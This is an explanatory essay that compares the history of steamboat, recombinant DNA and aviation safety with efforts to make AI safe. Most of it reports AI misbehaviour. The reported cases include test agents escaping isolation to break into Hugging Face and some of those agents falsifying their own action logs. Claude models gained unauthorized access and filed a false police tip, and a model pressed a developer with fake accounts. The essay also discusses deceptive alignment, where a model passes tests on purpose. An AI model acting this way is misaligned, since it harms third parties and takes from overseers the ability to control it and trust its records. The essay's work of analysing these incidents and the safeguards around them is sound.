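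The steamboat record allows a rough estimate of what such a delay cost. Explosions killed about 150 people a year on the western rivers between 1845 and 1852. In the years after the 1852 act, the explosion rate was between 42% and 77% below its earlier trend. If the same act had taken effect in 1845 and deaths had fallen in proportion, then

150 × (0.42 to 0.77) × 8 years ≈ 500 to 920 lives saved

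The true number is probably lower, because better pumps and gauges account for some of the improvement after 1852. But Congress learned little from the extra years that was not already in print by 1845. The Franklin Institute's reports were several years old by then, and the locked valve and the pressure test were much older.

Two similar cases in aviation are the ambiguous clearance that led to the crash near Dulles and the optional receivers that might have prevented the collision near Washington.

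These cases do not refute Wildavsky's argument, but they show that it works only if someone reports the error and the people who can correct it have a reason to do so. Lawsuits can give a company that reason by making it pay for the harm it causes. Yet Wildavsky was very critical of American liability law. A 1988 review published by the Cato Institute objected that compensation can make new technologies more acceptable by spreading the losses from accidents. The families of steamboat passengers rarely sued, so owners could survive many errors without learning much from them.

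### The pause on recombinant DNA

Writing about early X-ray protection, Malone describes a common pattern in which standards and laws come after innovation. Research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, was an exception.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Mertz described her plan at a summer course, and on June 28 her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw little danger at first, but he postponed the experiment after consulting colleagues.

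By 1973 new methods had made it much easier to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. On July 26, 1974, Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied.

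About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975, joined by lawyers, officials and journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes: they should plan containment as part of each experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. Some containment was physical, and some was biological, such as the use of bacteria that would supposedly die outside the laboratory. The scientists also agreed to defer the experiments they considered most dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations.

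The safeguards arrived about five years after Pollack's call and before anyone was known to have suffered harm. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) examined what made this possible. The field was small, respected scientists led the effort, and the NIH could make its guidelines a condition of funding. On the last night, a law professor alarmed the participants by explaining who might have to pay if an experiment hurt somebody. Many also feared that Congress would write rules for them if they did not write their own.

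Most of the usual causes of delay were weak or missing. Researchers had little old equipment to replace, and few companies were yet involved. Those who would do the experiments were also among the most likely to catch an infection. The hazard was unproven but specific and immediate, since laboratories could do the experiments at once. Grace found almost no sign that the conference tried to prepare for dangers more than a few years away.

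### Whether the danger was real

The feared hazard from recombinant DNA probably did not exist. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented danger to public health. He accepted that the people who had seen no risk were right. The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the years and no harm followed. This is stronger evidence than the early safety record alone, because precautions might have prevented accidents in the early years.

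Some scientists doubted the danger at the time. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter calling for the pause but soon changed his mind. He and two other prominent biologists, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the conference's final document.

The pause was not unreasonable just because the scientists were wrong about the danger, since a small chance of a new epidemic could justify delaying some experiments for seven months. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better, and she could not settle the question.

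It is also unclear whether the safeguards would have worked against a real danger. The weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its makers believed. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would prevent half the illness if the organism caused a stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single outbreak would destroy civilization.

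Other critics objected to who made the decisions. The organizers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and most of the participants were scientists who wanted the research to continue. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and another organizer, Maxine Singer, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. Berg defended the agenda by saying that the excluded problems were still far off, while the scientists had to decide at once whether planned experiments could go ahead.

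Asilomar shows that safeguards do not always lag behind harm. It is poor evidence that people can identify the right hazards in advance, because the hazard it addressed seems to have been imaginary. Its rules did allow the learning that Wildavsky wanted, since the NIH loosened them as evidence accumulated.

Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, in which money and deep ethical disagreements played a larger part. Commercial interests had begun to affect recombinant DNA research before the conference met. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. Within a few years, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

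## Whether AI can be made safe by trial and error

The biologists at Asilomar agreed on precautions before their experiments were known to have hurt anyone. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI doesn't need such an unusual approach. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made airliners safe, by building, testing and improving it over decades. He made the comparison in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*.

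### The turbojet argument

LeCun begins by arguing that imagining failures is easier than preventing them. Almost anyone can think of hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up, but few people can design one that doesn't, and most of us could not follow an explanation of how they do it. A long list of ways AI might go wrong therefore does not show that engineers will be unable to prevent those failures.

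He adds that nobody has a good design yet for a superintelligent system, one that surpasses people at nearly everything. In his view, asking how to make it safe today is like asking how to make turbojets reliable before there were any. He also argues that developers would test such a system first, just as nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight. Decades of fine-tuning made airliners very safe, and he expects AI to become safe the same way.

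TIME's editors inserted a note in the interview saying that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. The note is consistent with LeCun's point, which was about where the process ended. The Comet also shows a gap in his example, because its engines gave little trouble but its cabin broke. Engineers can make one part reliable and miss a hazard it creates elsewhere.

LeCun has repeated the argument since. In July 2025, in a public conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner was to blow up. He was referring to future systems of a kind he proposes, which would pursue a set objective and be unable to break their built-in guardrails. He acknowledged that nobody has worked out how to design those guardrails. In October 2026, by then running his own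 company, he told reporters in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). Forlini (2026) also reported his views that month in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

A new kind of AI is closer to the Comet than to the next jetliner, which is his comparison. Today's airliners draw on some 70 years of learning about jets. The Comet came at the start of that period, and two Comets broke up within three months of each other.

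When Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* interviewed LeCun in 2025, he objected that governments regulate aircraft heavily and AI hardly at all. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs careful testing and official approval, but that chatbots do not because they can do so little harm. His answer works for single-purpose products but less well for a general-purpose model, which can write an essay for one customer and operate a computer for another.

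### What trial and error needs

Learning from failure depends on several conditions that LeCun mostly takes for granted. The older technologies met some of them better than others.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| People survive the failure and can try again | Every case; the deadliest air accident killed 583 | None |
| Somebody notices the harm | Boiler explosions | X-ray cancers, which took about 20 years to appear |
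| Somebody can trace the cause | The Comet lost near Elba | House fires that destroyed the evidence |
| There is time to fix the fault | Wooden Fokker airliners, after the crash of 1931 | The second Comet and 737 MAX crashes, three and four months after the first |
| The machine does not work against its testers | Every case | None |

Harm will probably be easier to notice and trace in some uses of AI, as it is with vehicles, than in others, which will be more like social media feeds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that when a vehicle hurts someone, it is fairly easy to tell whether the product failed. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, although billions of people use them.

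Unlike the other conditions, the first and last always held. No boiler or aircraft could have killed everyone, and none worked better because it was being inspected, though manufacturers sometimes worked against their inspectors, as when Boeing kept a test pilot's slow reaction from the FAA. We therefore cannot learn from the history of these machines how well trial and error would work without those two conditions, and LeCun's critics think AI may lack both.

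### A failure with no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, argues that people may get only one attempt at a system powerful enough to take control from them. After two Comet airliners broke up, researchers could still test a third. If a superintelligent system got out of control, there might be nobody left who could correct the design.

LeCun uses the example of a transatlantic jet to argue, against Yudkowsky, that developers would test an AI system before relying on it. But a test is safe only while the system is too weak to take control or has no access to anything that would let it. The first time a system could take control, it would be in a situation that no earlier test had reproduced. LeCun's better answer is that progress will be gradual. He expects machines about as intelligent as a rat or a cat to come well before any that match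 people, which would give engineers time to learn. If each step is small, the last safe test will at least resemble the next real use.

Yudkowsky's objection has some force even if most failures are survivable. Suppose engineers have to learn from a certain number of serious failures, and that each has the same chance of being irrecoverable. Then

chance of getting through = (1 − chance that a failure is irrecoverable)^(number of failures)

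As an invented example, if each of 100 AI failures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that people can't recover from, the chance of surviving all 100 is about 90%. It falls to about 37% if the risk per failure is 1 in 100. No aircraft crash carried this kind of risk, so engineers could learn from any number of them. The odds for AI improve if failures are less severe, or if engineers can learn the same lessons from fewer failures.

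### A wind tunnel for AI

Some writers on AI safety think the Wright brothers found a way to learn with fewer real failures. Their kites, gliders and wind tunnel let them solve most of the problem of control before they risked a powered flight. On this view, AI developers should look for their own equivalents, which might include experiments on weaker models, trials in simulated environments and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

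A substitute test is useful only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, with self-driving cars. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero needed only hours because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and losing a game hurts nobody. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to learn on real roads and could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. An AI system that deals with people, companies and other software is much more like a self-driving car than like AlphaZero.

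They also describe a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly repeating a diagnosis that it was supposed to make first. De Havilland's test cabin had given similarly misleading results.

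### Systems that could pass the test on purpose

A wing doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, but some researchers fear that an AI system could recognize a test, behave well until it had enough power, and only then cause harm. They call this deceptive alignment, where "aligned" means doing what the developer or user intends. Aircraft with the same fault would fly perfectly for decades, until every country depended on them, and then all crash at once.

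Deception would make passing a safety test much weaker evidence that an AI system is safe. Suppose 5% of new systems are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those and never fails a safe one. A system that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous systems recognize the test and behave well four times out of five, it catches only 18% of them, and a system that passes has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. That is only slightly below the original 5%, and the developers couldn't tell from the results that the test was working so poorly.

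LeCun doubts that an AI system would have a reason to deceive anyone. He told TIME that the desire to dominate evolved in hierarchical social species, and that orangutans are smart but have no such desire. This responds to the claim that intelligence alone makes a system want power, but not to the possibility that a system would seek power to achieve another goal that its developers specified badly. His guardrails might prevent that too, if somebody can design them, but the large language models that companies now sell do not work that way. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune such models not to give dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of his optimism, consider such training very easy to defeat. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, often has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

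Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, which they cannot do with a human liar, and can use other AI systems to look for deception. They also want the main protection to come from measures outside the model, such as secure networks and limits on what each system may access. These would still work, at least partly, if a test missed something.

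"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The term fairly describes how little anyone knows. But deceptive alignment would be harder to measure than an asteroid's path, because a deceptively aligned model would behave differently when tested.

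### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that there will be enough time. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products, which takes much longer. They argue that the benefits and risks come mainly from adoption, so society would have time to adjust even if laboratory progress were very rapid.

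The history of electricity supports this. Electric motors did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation that may arise and regulators often insist on such tests. Organizations also try a new system on minor tasks before letting it make important decisions. Narayanan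 and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This kind of trial and error should catch a clumsy system, but not one that behaved well in minor tasks in order to get important ones.

They do not expect the market to produce safety on its own. They list steamboats and early aviation among the industries in which companies neglected safety because other people suffered the consequences, and credit regulation with ending the practice. But they think safety has helped companies succeed in self-driving cars. Waymo, which they consider the most careful of four developers, leads the field, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

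They also leave out military AI and acknowledge two other exceptions. A single company might become so large that one of its accidents would be catastrophic, or people might adopt a new use too quickly for regulators to step in. When they wrote, they had seen no such rapid adoption in dangerous work.

### The pace in 2026

By 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies thought time was running short. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes an essay of September 12 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models then could not work coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now called the situation "totally different" and warned that without better safeguards, AI might within 6 to 12 months be able to direct swarms of agents that could take over large parts of the internet.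 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had written in July that AI's capabilities were growing faster than researchers' understanding of them.

These are forecasts rather than measurements, and they come from people who sell AI. The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026) notes a suspicion that the companies would use a slowdown to raise money. But calling your own product dangerous is an unusual way to sell it, and the executives know more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do.

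Amodei is writing about what models can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about where people use them, so both sides could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is weakest where it claims that risk comes mainly from adoption. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers during tests, before any customer had chosen to trust them with that kind of work. Slow adoption by hospitals and airlines does not protect against an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

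Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. A year or two is short by the standards of older technologies. Even the fatigue test for airliner cabins took four years, and the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months over a fault that investigators had already found.

AI has one advantage over boilers and houses. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once, so the installation delay could be close to zero. This does not hold for open models, which anyone can download and keep. Outsiders can study open models and probably find their faults sooner, which is partly why LeCun favors them, but the developer cannot recall the faulty copies.

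### The climber and the chalk

Trial and error works best if the first failures are small. In 2024, three philosophers used a similar thought to argue against safety measures themselves. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same form:

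1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to every safeguard. An aircraft maintenance checklist, for instance, does not obviously make aircraft more dangerous later.

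This argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. If AI becomes twice as dangerous each year and a safeguard delays the first failure by three years, that failure will be eight times as bad. The safeguard does harm if failure is certain either way, but it reduces the expected harm if it has more than a seven in eight chance of preventing the failure for good. That standard is demanding but not impossible, and the calculation leaves out everything people might learn or gain in the three years.

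Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. In one, optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and because safety requires a precision that destruction does not. Even if AI helped safety keep pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once the systems were powerful enough.

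Others would accept that failures will happen but limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they warn that such measures may also change when failures happen, and that less predictable timing raises the average harm if danger is growing quickly. If danger starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, a failure certain to come in year 5 does 32 units of harm. A failure equally likely to come in year 3 or year 7 does either 8 or 128 units, an average of 68.

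The third group, whom they call holists, look beyond the first failure. Some expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even a disaster, which the philosophers consider a gamble. Others compare AI with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. They argue that if we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. The philosophers accept this example but doubt that AI disasters would be as independent of one another as these attacks.

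A holist may also say that people learn more from a serious failure than from a trivial one, which is close to LeCun's view. The philosophers answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. Aviation counts against this answer. Larger airliners made the worst crashes deadlier, but the risk per boarding still fell steeply because people learned between crashes. They also learned from near misses, without needing a crash, a source of learning the paper does not discuss.

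The argument is stronger against safety measures that mainly help a company build a more powerful system sooner. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that looks safe may attract more investment and so bring a catastrophe closer. Even then, companies could avoid a worse disaster by no longer building more powerful systems, rather than by leaving out the safeguards. The philosophers list bans on some kinds of AI research among the policies that their argument might support.

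## Safety institutions borrowed for AI, 2025 to 2026

Airlines learned between crashes because organizations collected reports of near misses, investigated accidents and published what they found. Insurers did similar work for boilers and wiring by paying for inspections and tests. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, researchers and lawmakers tried to build institutions like these for AI. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that much was still missing.

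### The Hugging Face breach

To test how well its models could break into software, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task on its own. It tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but some got around both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. No person had told them to. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues to how OpenAI's software would score their answers.

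Impossible tasks contributed to this behavior. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and others reaching the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until July 20. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR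 urges independent root-cause investigations*.

About six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack, roughly as long as between the United crew's mistake near Dulles in 1974 and the TWA crash. OpenAI's warning only had to get from one team to another, while United's had to go through the FAA to reach another airline.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on August 26. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

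### Reporting incidents and near misses

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, proposes a joint body for AI modeled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Every AI product would have a button for reporting unsafe results to the company and to this body, which would also analyze data from the AI systems.

A button would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because no customer was using the agents, but routine data analysis might have helped. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on the tests involved. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

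The closest thing to a shared record of incidents so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026 it used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to report 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. But AI has no equivalent of NASA's reporting system, and an engineer who reports a colleague's mistake has nothing like the limited immunity that pilots get.

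Companies also mostly decide for themselves what to look for and what to disclose. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports a fourth case, from January, which that search had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material to send to METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

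In October, Anthropic disclosed some cases it considered less serious. In one, a Claude model used a police website to submit a false tip about a murder. In another, agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg's. The Trump administration responded by telling AI companies to notify anyone their models affect. A false tip in a murder case could do more harm than some computer break-ins, and there is no agreed scale for ranking the two.

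European Union law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The bill would require reports within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were running an unreleased model in a test, so the bill apparently would not have required the company to report the accident that prompted it.

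Lawmakers have some reason to exempt tests from reporting rules, because testers try to provoke bad behavior and would otherwise have to report it constantly. They could still avoid most of those reports by exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the laboratory.

### Investigating accidents

On July 28, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation might take months.

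The next day OpenAI agreed to a narrower one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They interviewed nine researchers and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and provided only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators substantially revised their findings after each of two return visits, so the short visit would have produced a much poorer account.

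The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack, which matters because bad behavior sometimes has an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a model that seemed to resist being shut down. It was confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. The behavior disappeared when researchers told it which instruction took priority, a test that investigators can't run with only transcripts.

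The transcripts were also flawed, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Flight recorders do not have this problem, since aircraft do not tamper with them. The investigators found only cases of falsification that were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

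The investigation of the 2025 collision near Washington worked very differently.

| | Collision near Washington | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigator | The NTSB, a federal agency | Three researchers from METR and Redwood |
| Authority | Federal law | An agreement with OpenAI |
| Scope | Included the regulator's own failures | Seven agreed questions, which left out OpenAI's safeguards and its response |
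| Control over publication | The NTSB | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Time until the findings | About 12 months | About 6 weeks |

The AI investigation was much faster, and OpenAI did not pay for it. The investigators say their report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. The removed material included information about how the main model had been trained and used. The report also left out the questions an air accident investigator would consider central: why the model behaved this way, why the safeguards failed and whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI answered some of them in its own report, which the outside investigators did not check.

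A reader commenting on the copy of their report on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, blamed OpenAI for these restrictions. The reader wanted companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, by law if necessary.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a bill on November 18 that would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The board would recommend ways to prevent further incidents but could not regulate companies or assign legal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. This design is reasonable because people speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them.

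It also means that others can ignore the recommendations. The NTSB made 50 after the Washington collision. When House leaders claimed that their bill addressed them, the board published a side-by-side comparison showing where the bill fell short, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths* (2026). The head of the FAA said his agency could act on the cockpit equipment without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026). An independent investigator can at least make such delays embarrassing. METR could not have done this for OpenAI's repairs because it had agreed not to examine them.

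### Testing and audit by outsiders

Underwriters Laboratories could test a fuse without knowing anything about the company that made it, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI auditors should examine a whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. Such an audit might have revealed that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on some of its riskiest tests.

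Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or audit AI and might gain from its advice, though they also know the obstacles well.

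A METR review from October shows how limited outside checks still were. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's written report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expected later reviews to have better terms because Anthropic had since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

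In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. That month six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary, and companies can withdraw voluntary commitments when they become inconvenient.

Some states have gone further. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Congress may limit such laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding requirements on audits and incident reports. In November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but the text had not yet appeared. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may still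 move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Another proposal, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency test powerful models before their release. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, or 60 with an extension. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An executive order of June 2 had set up only voluntary access to models. A review before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

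How to pay auditors is another problem, as it was with the steamboat inspectors of 1838. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently seek alternatives to having the audited company pay. METR relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in six months. Even so, its investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI because they needed OpenAI's model to analyze the evidence. Auditors who hold companies' secrets may also attract thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

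### Insurance

Insurance is the least developed of the four institutions. Hartford inspected boilers because it paid when they exploded. An insurer that had to pay for damage caused by OpenAI's agents would have had a similar reason to ask which safeguards OpenAI used in its internal tests.

Insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, so that companies know what their policies cover. They also want governments to buy frontier AI only from companies with insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Brundage's coauthors include two people from the AI Underwriting Company and one from UL Solutions, which descends from Underwriters Laboratories.

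AI is harder to insure than boilers because so many customers use the same model. The insurer of 10,000 boilers in the earlier example could expect about ten claims a year, and the number would rarely exceed 20. Now suppose it covers 10,000 businesses that all use one AI model, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fault that costs every business $10,000. The average cost is the same:

0.001 × 10,000 × $10,000 = $100,000 a year

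But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in one year in a thousand it owes $100 million. It must hold far more money in reserve, and it has no steady stream of small claims to help it estimate the true risk. It could limit its losses by capping what it pays, but then it would have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. No insurer could pay for the kind of disaster Yudkowsky fears.

### Where AI differs from boilers and aircraft

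Insurers, auditors and regulators would all like to know how often AI systems cause harm, but nobody has agreed what to divide the harm by. Anthropic's two searches give very different rates for almost the same incidents:

3 incidents ÷ 141,000 transcripts = 1 in 47,000

4 incidents ÷ 481 million transcripts ≈ 1 in 120 million

The first figure is about 2,500 times the second. The smaller search covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, while the larger one included a lot of less risky work. Dividing by hours of operation or by number of customers would give different figures. The number of incidents also depends on how they are counted, since the Hugging Face breach could count as one accident or as 700 agents misbehaving.

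A model's danger also depends on how people use it. After the breach, OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that this setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. Testing the model alone would therefore be a poor way to judge its safety in either setting.

This supports an argument by Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who applies Leveson's later work to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because hazards arise from the whole system, including its people and institutions. For example, programmers can adjust a model that predicts crime until its output passes a statistical fairness test. If police then use it in neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, they will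 still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model.

Dobbe's most serious example is a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deeply into debt. There was no single event like a crash, so an institution that waits for accidents might never have started an investigation.

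Tests can also mislead when a model recognizes them. In an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Improved training may have made them safer, or they may have recognized the test.

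Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make even an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. An investigation as long as the NTSB's would often end after the developer had replaced the model. It could still be useful if the fault lay in the company's procedures, as much of it did in OpenAI's case, because procedures outlast any one model.

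### Should governments wait?

These weaknesses give opponents of early mandates a good argument. If nobody knows which tests predict harm, a law may require the wrong ones. Companies would spend money to pass them, and the public would trust the results too much. Steamboat inspectors made a similar mistake with the Evans safety guard. Brundage and colleagues favor audits but also worry that they could become a formality.

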